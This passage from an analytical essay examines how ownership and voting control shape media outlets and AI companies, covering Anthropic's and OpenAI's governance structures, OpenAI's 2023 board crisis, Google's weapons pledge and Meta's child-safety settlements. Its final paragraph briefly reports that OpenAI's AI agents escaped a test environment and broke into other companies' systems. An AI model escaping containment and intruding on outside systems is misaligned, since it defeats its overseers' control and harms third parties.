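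| Editorials about politics | 78.9% | 86.8% | 81.9% | 87.6% | about 2 points |

The editorial pages hardly changed relative to each other, perhaps because they already covered little except politics. Political coverage on the front page increased a great deal. The 2008 election explains some of this increase, but it was about as large without campaign stories, and *USA Today* and *The Washington Post* increased their political coverage much less.

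Pew Research Center's *So, Just How Different Is Rupert Murdoch's New Wall Street?* (2008) reports an even steeper rise, from 5% to 18% of front-page space, while news about companies fell from 30% to 14%. Pew measured space instead of counting stories. It also compared the four months before the sale with three months in the middle of the presidential primaries, so its figures include more of the election's effect. Some changes lasted. In 2011 Pew found that health and medicine had dropped from 6% of the front page in 2007 to 2% in most years since.

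Archer and Clinton measured how much politics the *Journal* printed, but not which side it favoured, and they left Murdoch's motive open. He may have wanted a more political newspaper even at the risk of losing subscribers. He may also have thought that politics would sell, as it had at Fox News. The *Journal*'s circulation held steady in the year after the sale while the *Times*'s fell by 3.6%, so there is no sign that the *Journal* lost readers because of the change.

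A television deal ten years later also provides evidence on slant. In September 2017 Sinclair Broadcast Group, a large chain with a conservative reputation, bought 14 local stations from Bonten Media Group. Martin and McCrain (2019) used transcripts from before and after the purchase to compare the acquired stations that produced their own news with other stations in the same cities. According to their summary for Good Authority, a political science site, Sinclair's new stations increased coverage of national politics by roughly 25% and reduced coverage of local politics by roughly 10%, relative to the other stations. The new stations also moved significantly to the right.

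Martin and McCrain measured slant with a version of the congressional phrase method. After Sinclair bought the stations, their coverage moved to the right by about one standard deviation of the differences between stations, although it had leaned slightly left before. The stations lost about 600 viewing households per programme, or 2.5% of a typical audience, a drop that could be due to chance. If viewers had wanted more conservative news, the audience should have grown.

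Cost probably explains Sinclair's move to national news, but its owners' politics is the more natural explanation for its slant to the right. Sinclair owned nearly 200 stations and could show the same national segment on all of them, whereas a report on a city council is useful in only one city. Coverage of scandals involving President Trump also rose about as much as coverage of foreign policy, and a purely partisan owner would probably have avoided covering the scandals more. But saving money doesn't require a chain to move to the right, because it could share liberal or neutral segments just as cheaply. Other television groups have changed local coverage in different directions after buying stations.

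### How all these results can be right

An owner can change one outlet a great deal even if ownership explains little of the difference between outlets in general. Suppose 100 newspapers each have a different owner. Five owners push their papers one unit to the right, and the other 95 print whatever sells. If everything except ownership produces a variance of 1, ownership adds 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, or about 4.5% of the total. That is close to the estimate for real newspapers, even though each of the five owners moved their paper as far, by this measure, as Sinclair did.

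The newspaper study is therefore weak evidence about any particular owner. It suggests that most newspaper owners in 2005 did not impose their politics, but they may have held back because they would have lost readers or because they did not want to impose them. Gentzkow and Shapiro looked at three changes of ownership and found no clear sign that the papers' politics moved towards those of their new owners' other papers. Three sales are too few to rule out an owner like Sinclair among the hundreds they didn't examine.

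The outlets also had different kinds of customers. A local newspaper with the wrong slant risked losing many readers. Local television viewers also want the weather, sport and crime reports, so they may put up with political segments they dislike, at least for a while. The stations Sinclair already owned had much smaller audiences than their local rivals, which suggests that the loss of viewers could grow over time. *The Wall Street Journal* had readers all over the country, so it could change its subject matter without clashing with the politics of any one town.

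### What carries over to AI companies

The New York Times Company owned newspapers from New York to Florida and could tailor each one to its town. An AI company sells much the same model everywhere. Customers can adjust it with their own instructions, but the company chooses the defaults, and training a separate model for every market would be expensive. In this respect an AI company is more like Sinclair than a newspaper chain. A controller's decision about what a model refuses to do, or about the political slant of its answers, can reach every customer at almost no extra cost.

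Most customers also buy a model as a bundle of features. A business that wants a model to write software will care about its skill, speed and price, and may barely notice how it discusses immigration. Controllers should therefore have the most freedom over features that few customers pay for, and much less over those that decide a sale, especially as dissatisfied customers can often switch to a rival's model, which readers of most local newspapers could not do.

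Donation scores are less useful for studying AI companies. They place people on a line from Democrat to Republican, but two founders who give to the same party may disagree about whether to publish a model for anyone to download. If donations failed to predict AI companies' conduct, that would mean very little, because they might measure the wrong values. Chin and colleagues estimated an average effect of leaders' politics using 249 chief executives, but there are far too few AI companies to do the same.

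The comparison between the *Journal* and the *Times* needed only one sale. If an AI company were sold, researchers could use the same design to compare it with its rivals. They would need rivals that faced the same customers and laws over the same months, and a measure of conduct that existed before anyone expected the sale, such as how long each company tests a model before release.

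## Who holds the votes at the leading AI companies

Comparing an AI company before and after a change of control requires knowing who controls it. Listed companies must disclose who owns their shares and what voting rights the shares carry, so outsiders can usually find out who could choose the board, block a merger or remove the chief executive. But they can't learn from these disclosures who made a particular decision, or why. A founder with most of the votes may leave a launch entirely to her staff. It is also possible for a chief executive to get his way for years with hardly any votes, because nobody wants to lose him.

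### The terms at seven companies

| Company and date | Controller | Share of votes | Economic stake | Who can remove the chief executive | Whose consent major changes need |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg | About 60% | About 12% | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Zuckerberg |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they agree | Just over 50% together | Roughly 12% together | The board, which the two can replace | Page and Brin, or one of them with other shareholders |
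| SpaceX, June 2026 | Elon Musk | More than 80% | About 42% | In practice, only Musk | Musk |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Seven founders in general votes; a trust for most board seats | 50.1% through one shared share, about 61% with their own | About 12.5% together | The board, most of which the trust elects | A majority of the founders, on anything that goes to a general vote |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | The OpenAI Foundation | Appoints every director | About a quarter | The board, which the foundation can replace | The foundation, and two state attorneys general for changes to their 2025 agreement |
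| Microsoft, 2025 | Nobody | Under 10% for the largest holder | Under 10% for the largest holder | The board | The board and a majority of shareholders |
| DeepSeek, early 2025 | Liang Wenfeng | A large majority | About 84% | Liang | Liang |

The dates matter because companies keep issuing and buying back shares. Alphabet's founders also own non-voting shares, so their economic stake is an estimate. DeepSeek is a private Chinese company that publishes far less than the others, so its row is the least certain.

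SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's AI company xAI, is the clearest case of a single controller. Musk is its chief executive, and the directors who could dismiss him need his votes to keep their seats. He has enough votes to win even if a two-thirds majority is required. If the shares he sells become ordinary shares, as is common, he could sell more than half of his stake and still outvote everyone else combined. Only an outside body could force him out, such as a court that barred him from running a listed company.

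Zuckerberg is in much the same position at Meta, though his economic stake is far smaller. Liang, who founded DeepSeek, also owns enough of it to win the two-thirds votes that Chinese company law requires for mergers and charter changes.

Page and Brin no longer run Alphabet, whose chief executive is Sundar Pichai. Each has roughly a quarter of the votes, so neither can choose the board alone. If they disagreed, the other shareholders would decide between them.

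Microsoft is a useful comparison because it has no controlling founder. Each share carries one vote, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, owns far less than 1% of the company. If Microsoft made the same choices about AI as Meta and Alphabet under similar conditions, that would be some evidence for the constraint account. It would not be conclusive, because Nadella has discretion of his own and might agree with those companies' founders.

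### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took no equity in the October 2025 restructuring, which turned the business into a public benefit corporation and gave the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, about a quarter of it. The foundation controls the board through a separate right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, since a quarter of the ordinary votes would not be enough to choose them. Microsoft received a slightly larger economic stake but no such right.

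The foundation and the company have largely the same directors. When the new structure took effect, all but one of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. To overrule the company, the foundation's board would therefore have to reject decisions that most of its own members had helped to make. The overlap also has an advantage, since directors who know the business are harder to mislead.

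Under the restructuring terms, the foundation has a safety committee that can stop a release, and the committee's chair is the foundation director who does not sit on the company's board. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. These terms let the directors sacrifice profit for safety, but also let them decide what counts as a safety question.

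Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries more about what happens when OpenAI tries to list its shares. He told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The foundation's control would then depend partly on investors, even though they cannot vote to remove it.

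### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The company's structure divides control between two groups. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to register the sale of its shares, describes five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Shares 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
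| F | A company that the seven founders own together | 50.1% of the general vote, through a single share | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

At Anthropic, the general vote elects three of the seven directors and decides most other stockholder questions, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Unlike ordinary high-vote shares, the single Class F share always carries 50.1% of that vote, so the founders win whenever they cast its votes, however many shares Anthropic sells.

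Founder LLC, which holds the share, has seven members: chief executive Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; Tom Brown; Jack Clark; Jared Kaplan; Sam McCandlish; and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to cast the Class F share, and a majority decides. Any four can therefore win a general vote even if the other three founders and every other shareholder vote against them, though those four would own only about 7% of the company. Another early employee, Benjamin Mann, is often listed as an Anthropic co-founder but does not belong to the LLC, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

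However, the founders' votes do not let them choose most of the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors, although one of those seats requires an additional approval. The trust can have up to five trustees, and one place was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees, who include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They choose new trustees by majority vote, after giving advance notice to a board committee that includes Daniela Amodei. Terms last one year, with no limit on renewals. Shareholders have no vote on who becomes a trustee.

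The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust has power only through the directors it elects. But if those four directors voted together, they would form a majority of the board and could dismiss him, and the founders could not use the general vote to remove them. On paper, Amodei is therefore much less secure than Musk or Zuckerberg, even though his group holds a majority of the votes.

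### How the founders could overrule the trust

The founders cannot overrule the trust alone, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October filing as allowing them to do so together with the employees. On that reading, the trust is a strong check on the founders only if they have lost the confidence of their staff. Staff are probably more likely to support the founders than not, because founders tend to hire people who share their aims. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, for example, staff pressure helped to bring him back within five days.

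Under the original terms of Anthropic's trust, stockholders could overrule the trust by a supermajority vote. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), which the trust's designers wrote, presents this as a safeguard for investors. The required supermajority would grow as Anthropic gained experience with the trust and the company's technology became more powerful.

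Critics thought the safeguard might defeat the trust's purpose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objects that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Fried considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's, but noted that under the terms in force in June 2026, a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

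The new share classes seem to address part of this criticism. Outside investors cannot win a general vote without the founders, so they probably cannot abolish the trust by themselves. This protects the trust from investors who want higher profits, but makes it depend more on the goodwill of the founders it is supposed to supervise.

### How much of Anthropic the founders own

Reports have put the founders' economic stake at about 10% or about 22%, depending on what they count. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, using figures from the prospectus, reports that each founder has between 237 million and 241 million Class A shares after the listing. Together they have about 1.67 billion, of which only about 1% are options and unvested stock units.

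The percentage this represents depends on which other shares are counted. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports from the final prospectus that Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company and Google's 1.77 billion are 13.4%, which implies about 13.2 billion shares in total. The underwriters then bought another 147 million. *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) gives the number of shares that employees may receive later, and its total matches the valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion reported in *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz).

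| Shares included in the total | Total | Founders' share |
|---|---|---|
| Class A only | About 7.6 billion | About 22% |
| Class A and Class N | About 13.3 billion | About 12.5% |
| The same, plus employees' options and unvested stock units | About 16.2 billion | About 10.3% |
| The same, plus shares reserved for future grants | About 18.2 billion | About 9.2% |

The 22% figure is the founders' share of the ordinary voting stock. It overstates their economic stake because it leaves out Class N, which has the same claim on profits. The 10% figure probably includes shares that employees do not own yet. The best current estimate is that the founders own about 12.5% of the company. Amazon and Google, neither of which has a general vote, each own slightly more than all seven founders combined.

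The founders therefore bear about 12.5 cents of every dollar that Anthropic gives up, and each bears less than two cents. They have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times on a draft of the filing. If they gave away that much of their present holdings, their joint stake would fall to about 2.5%. A costly choice by the company would then reveal little about how much the founders would personally sacrifice, although they might care a good deal about what the charities lost. The trustees have no economic stake and so no financial reason to resist a sacrifice, which means even a mild conviction could lead them to support one.

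### What happens as founders leave

A founder can lose their place in the LLC by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others legal "cause" to remove them. As members leave, fewer votes are needed to direct the Class F share, so three could do it in a group of five and two in a group of three. The founders' extra voting power starts to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Because successors count, it could continue after most of the original seven are gone.

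Once the Class F share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size that serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. Someone who bought most of the shares would then need more than one annual election to replace the directors elected by shareholders. The trust would keep its own seats, and Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic from then on. He doubts that it would put safety first and calls it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

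The filing also covers the possibility that the trust's share passes to someone not committed to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit purpose, but Delaware law makes those duties hard to enforce, so they would probably restrain a determined new owner much less than the trust does.

### Warnings to investors, and two readings of them

In the draft filing that The Straits Times described, Anthropic warned investors that its structure could lead to decisions that hurt its finances, even over the long term, and lower the value of their shares. It might delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its public purpose. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports two more warnings from the prospectus, that the founders and the trust may have different interests from other shareholders, and that their powers could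 hinder an unwanted merger or takeover bid.

The last of these would prevent the process by which Hart and Zingales expected public companies to lose their scruples, because a buyer who cares only about money can acquire most of Anthropic's stock and still lose every general vote.

The warnings are weaker evidence that Anthropic will put purpose before profit. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly so that disappointed investors can't sue them for hiding one. Warning that it may give up profit does a company little harm if investors don't believe it. Investors were clearly not put off, since Anthropic sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it first proposed. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

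One sacrifice Anthropic named was its choice not to develop image and video generators, which it called commercially attractive, so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. That choice may be costly, but it may also be good business for a company that is short of chips and earns most of its money from other products.

Defenders of the structure stress stability and shared responsibility. Anthropic describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and clients in 2023 that a crisis like OpenAI's could not happen at Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, agreed that stability was a priority, but told TheWrap for *After OpenAI’s Chaos,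 Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that she thought something similar could happen there. The terms support Hadfield's view, because a board majority that the founders did not elect can still dismiss the chief executive.

Amazon and Google have no vote in Anthropic's general elections, but they supply its computing power, resell its models and compete with it. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon and about $121 billion with Google over roughly the next decade, whether or not it uses all the capacity. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission, says they create deep conflicts of interest.

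The listing brought Anthropic about $117 billion in new money, but its contracts require payments of about $70.7 billion in the year from October 2026, out of roughly $900 billion in total. A policy that sharply reduced revenue could soon make those payments difficult. This is good evidence that suppliers could constrain the founders without holding any votes, but not that they have done so. Zinner makes the same point about the suppliers' contractual rights.

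### One controller, or a group that must agree

When one person has most of the votes, a change in that person's values can change the company. When a group decides by majority, a change in one member's values usually doesn't affect the decision. Suppose a candidate for Anthropic's board promises longer safety tests, which the founders expect to cost the company 3 units of profit. The seven founders value the extra testing at 0, 1, 2, 2.5, 4, 5 and 6. Three think it is worth the cost and four do not, so the candidate loses.

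An outsider might conclude that the founders care little about safety, although three of them care a lot. The result depends on the founder in the middle, who values the testing at 2.5. The candidate would win if that value rose to 3.5, but would still lose if the most cautious founder became twice as cautious. If one founder left, the company's direction could therefore change or stay the same, depending on which founder it was.

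Decisions that need the consent of two separate bodies are even harder to interpret. If the founders and the trust must both agree to change a policy, either can keep it against the other's wishes. A policy that stays in place for years may then reflect the values of only one of them.

Dario Amodei's opinions are a poor guide to how the LLC would vote unless his views fall in the middle of the founders' range or he can persuade the others. But as chief executive he directs the company's daily work, and most decisions about when to release a model never go to a shareholder vote.

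## Cases in which boards, staff, investors or governments moved an AI company

Few disputes about how an AI company should behave come to a shareholder vote. Employees can threaten to quit, investors can withhold money and governments can sue, no matter who controls the votes. When a company changes course under such pressure, its leaders evidently had less freedom to act than their legal powers suggested. But the change may not last once the pressure eases, and it may reveal little about what the leaders wanted.

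### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that governed OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. OpenAI (2023) announced that Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, would be interim chief executive. The directors explained only that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. The nonprofit had no shareholders who could replace its directors, so they formally had about as much authority as a board can have.

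By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces their demands that every director resign, that two new independent directors take over, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, return. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although as a director he had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

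Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI but had no seat on its board. Its leverage came from promising jobs to everyone who left. Hundreds of employees could therefore leave together and continue much the same work, which would have left the directors governing a company with hardly any staff. In their letter, the employees claimed that the board had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors gave in to the threat, though they had less reason to do so if they believed this.

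Altman was back within five days of his dismissal. The directors won some concessions. Adam D'Angelo, one of those who had dismissed him, kept his seat, and Altman did not rejoin the board until March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the affair. He was still running the company in late 2026, about three years later.

Several of the people involved described those days under oath in 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged helping Altman return (Daily Tribune, *Musk-OpenAI clash pulls in Microsoft*, 2026) but denied putting pressure on the board (Republic World, *'Amateur City'*). He recalled being "very worried that the employees were going to leave en masse" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI board drama, 'amateur city'*). The job offer, which made the employees' threat credible, probably matters more than whether he also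 argued with the directors.

OpenAI's board could choose who ran the company but couldn't make anyone work for that person. A founder with most of the votes faces the same limit, since researchers can leave Meta even though nobody can outvote Mark Zuckerberg. At OpenAI, the staff used this power to keep Sam Altman in place. He had no voting control and no equity, but his employees' loyalty protected him better than votes would have protected an unpopular founder. Pressure from staff can therefore increase a leader's discretion as well as reduce it.

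A board's formal power also depends on knowing what the company is doing. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies, so she is not a neutral witness. If she is right, the directors had no chance to use their authority over OpenAI's most important product.

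### Why 747 signatures reveal so little about motive

OpenAI's employees held a form of equity. Press reports at the time described a plan to let them sell some of it at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Three engineers, each with $2 million of equity, could all sign the letter for different reasons. One cares only about the money, another thinks the board has betrayed OpenAI's mission, and the third distrusts Altman but thinks the company will collapse without him. The third engineer resembles Murati, who testified that Altman was "creating chaos" and at times deceived her, but that she wanted him to stay because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever likewise said he had come to fear that the dismissal would destroy the company.

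Comparing employees who had a lot of equity with recent recruits who had little would do almost nothing to separate these motives. 97% of the staff signed, so nearly everyone in both groups must have done so. Refusing may also have been awkward once most colleagues had signed. Signing carried little risk of unemployment, because the letter mentioned Microsoft's promise of jobs.

The OpenAI crisis is strong evidence that a board may be unable to enforce its decisions without the support of staff and investors. It does little to establish whether employees valued the mission, the money or Altman himself.

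### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI proposed restructuring as a more conventional company, which would have made it easier to raise money but ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end that oversight, and in October it completed the restructuring with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still in control.

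The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes OpenAI's retreat to prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta. Jennings had an obvious interest in claiming credit, but OpenAI also cited its talks with the two offices when it announced the change.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had no vote at OpenAI, but either could have taken it to court. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Even a delay would have been expensive. The Japanese investor SoftBank had disclosed that its planned investment of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

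Both states obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The most detailed are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

| What the states obtained | Its limit |
|---|---|
| The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them | Only while it keeps a special class of shares, which its own board may give up |
| The foundation's safety committee can stop a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit | Nothing obliges the committee to use this power |
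| California gets 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control or mission, or to losing its right to appoint directors | The memorandum gives California no veto |
| Within a year, at least two foundation directors must not sit on the company's board | The others may sit on both |
| The company publishes a report on its mission at least once a year, and its senior staff meet the attorney general's office every quarter if asked | OpenAI assesses its own progress |

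Three weeks' notice is useful because it gives California time to ask a court to intervene. The attorney general can hire experts to examine a proposed change at the foundation's expense, and the agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing. But how much the agreement protects depends on whether a future attorney general wants to use it.

Critics doubted that OpenAI's foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", since he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. The dismissal of Altman was arguably one attempt to do so, and its failure supports his point. But the foundation may also have had no reason to intervene if it agreed with management. Its control would be better tested if the safety committee opposed a release that OpenAI's managers wanted.

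Microsoft also bargained with OpenAI. According to Fortune (2025), it gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power, but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also kept access to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence and had it verified, whichever came first.

The restructuring supports the constraint account, since OpenAI's leaders wanted one structure and accepted another. But the attorneys general were defending a purpose that OpenAI's founders, including Altman and Brockman, had written in 2015, so the state was holding them to values they had once chosen. Musk, another founder, tried something similar with his lawsuit to reverse the restructuring and remove Altman from the board. The jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against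 OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

### Google's pledge on weapons

Google's staff had won a similar dispute five years before OpenAI's, though the result did not last. In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to withdraw and to promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published principles pledging not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms, but said it would still work with armed forces in other areas, such as cybersecurity and search and rescue.

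The employees had leverage because AI researchers were scarce and rivals wanted them. Agreeing to their demands also cost Google little. Google told staff that the contract was worth about $9 million, less than 0.01% of its parent company Alphabet's revenue that year. Leaked emails suggested that the work might grow to $250 million a year, which would still have been only about 0.2% of revenue.

That October, Google withdrew from bidding for a larger contract, a Pentagon cloud deal worth up to $10 billion. It said it could not be sure the work would fit its new principles, but also that it lacked some of the certifications the contract required, so it may not have been able to win anyway.

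In 2018 Larry Page and Sergey Brin held a majority of Alphabet's votes and were its chief executive and president. *The New York Times* reported that Brin had told employees it would be better for peace if the world's armed forces worked with international companies like Google rather than only with nationalistic defence contractors. If the report is accurate, Brin saw merit in the work, and the company gave it up anyway. He and Page may have yielded because they expected to lose good researchers, or they may not have cared much about a small contract. An outsider who knew only Brin's opinion would probably have predicted the wrong decision.

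In February 2025 Google removed the pledge after less than seven years. Demis Hassabis, who runs its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued in a blog post that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on national security and other goals.

Page and Brin had voting control both when Google made the pledge and when it dropped it, so their control cannot explain the change. Their views may have changed. The market certainly had, since Google's main American rivals had by then begun supplying defence agencies or their contractors. Google's staff probably had less influence too. In 2018 the company gave protesters most of what they asked for, but in 2024 it dismissed about 50 employees after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

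The founders could have used their votes to have the pledge written into Alphabet's charter, and managers would then have needed their consent to remove it. Instead, they left it as a company policy that managers could rewrite, which suggests they either did not value it highly or wanted to keep their options open.

Staff have since tried to organise across companies. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter in 2026 urging both companies to resist American military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had just penalised Anthropic for refusing to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating for the work. The Maven protest had persuaded one company to withdraw, but the Pentagon continued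 the project with other suppliers. A joint letter addresses that weakness by putting pressure on more than one supplier.

### Meta's shareholders fail and the states succeed

Meta's shareholders have asked for changes every year and lost. In 2023 all 13 of their proposals failed, according to Observer's *Mark Zuckerberg’s Voting Stake Renders Shareholders Powerless* (2023). One proposal, which would have given every share a single vote, failed even though most votes other than Zuckerberg's were in favor.

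In May 2026 a group of investors proposed that Meta study whether to tie executives' pay to improvements in child safety. Proxy Impact's *Shareholders Move to Link Meta Executive Pay to Child Safety* (2026), which the organisers wrote, reports that the co-sponsors held $800 million of Meta's stock. Zuckerberg had about 60% of the votes, so the proposal could not have passed without his support. Such resolutions are usually only requests, and a board may ignore one that passes.

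Meta also came under pressure from the courts, losing two child-safety cases in two days in March 2026. New Mexico won a $375 million penalty for misleading statements and failures to protect children, and a California court then found Meta and Google liable for designing addictive platforms that harmed young users. More than 2,400 other lawsuits were pending, and Meta's insurers refused to cover the claims. The verdicts did not immediately change how Meta rewarded its leaders. The organisers noted that on the day of the second verdict, Meta filed a bonus plan that would pay out in full only if the company's market value reached $9 trillion by 2031.

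A coalition of states sued Meta in October 2023. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. It agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years and to change how Facebook and Instagram work for teenagers (NPR, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The defaults for users under 18 include a two-hour daily limit and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta must also hide the number of likes on minors' posts, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer minors a feed that does not use personal data to choose what they see.

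An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and records and will report to the states. Most of the duties last ten years, and the courts can enforce or modify them, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Zuckerberg cannot use his votes to overturn a court order, so these changes should last longer than Google's pledge.

The money is a modest burden for Meta, averaging at most $1.7 billion a year, whereas the company expected to spend $135 billion to $145 billion on data centres and other capital investment in 2026. The limits on use could cost more, because Meta earns about 98% of its revenue from advertising and teenagers who spend less time on its platforms see fewer advertisements.

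If YouTube, TikTok and Snap agree to similar steps, the settlement's default limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one, and Meta pays more. Meta's chief legal officer said the plan would succeed only if the other platforms followed. Meta may have feared losing teenagers to its rivals more than it objected to the limits themselves. But it accepted even the milder terms only after a trial had begun and, PPC Land reports, after more than two years of negotiations. It also maintained that its conduct had always been lawful and reasonable, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry* (2026). The settlement is therefore weak evidence of what Zuckerberg wanted, though it is good evidence of what the states could make Meta do.

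The settlement did not reduce his control, and he defended it successfully two months later, when Meta planned to sell non-voting shares to raise some of the money it needed for AI. CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* reports that a special committee of the board proposed converting his high-vote shares into ordinary ones if he died, left the company or sold much of his stake. He indicated that he would not support this or any large stock sale that weakened his control, and Meta announced the plan without the conversion proposal. He did accept limits on how quickly he could sell the new shares he would receive. Meta's need for capital gave its directors a chance to bargain, but they could not raise the money on terms he rejected.

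### The employees' letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow faster than people could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and were not calling for a change of pace now.

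OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the idea. Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI's support was cautious. It said that AI might need pacing "at some point in the future", according to Reuters' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*.

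Unlike the letter OpenAI's staff wrote in 2023, this one was addressed to a government instead of the signatories' employers, and nobody threatened to resign. Many of the signatories were also company leaders, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao. Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark and Christopher Olah all signed, and those four are enough to cast the founders' majority vote at Anthropic. The letter therefore cannot count as staff pressure on reluctant controllers, at least at that company.

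The signatories wanted different things. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, hoped companies would design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

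The letter's effects, if any, are hard to identify. OpenAI paused training that summer, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said a security breach had forced the pause. OpenAI had revealed the breach a week before the letter appeared. Its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A researcher who compared AI companies' conduct in June and August could easily credit the letter with changes that the breach had caused.

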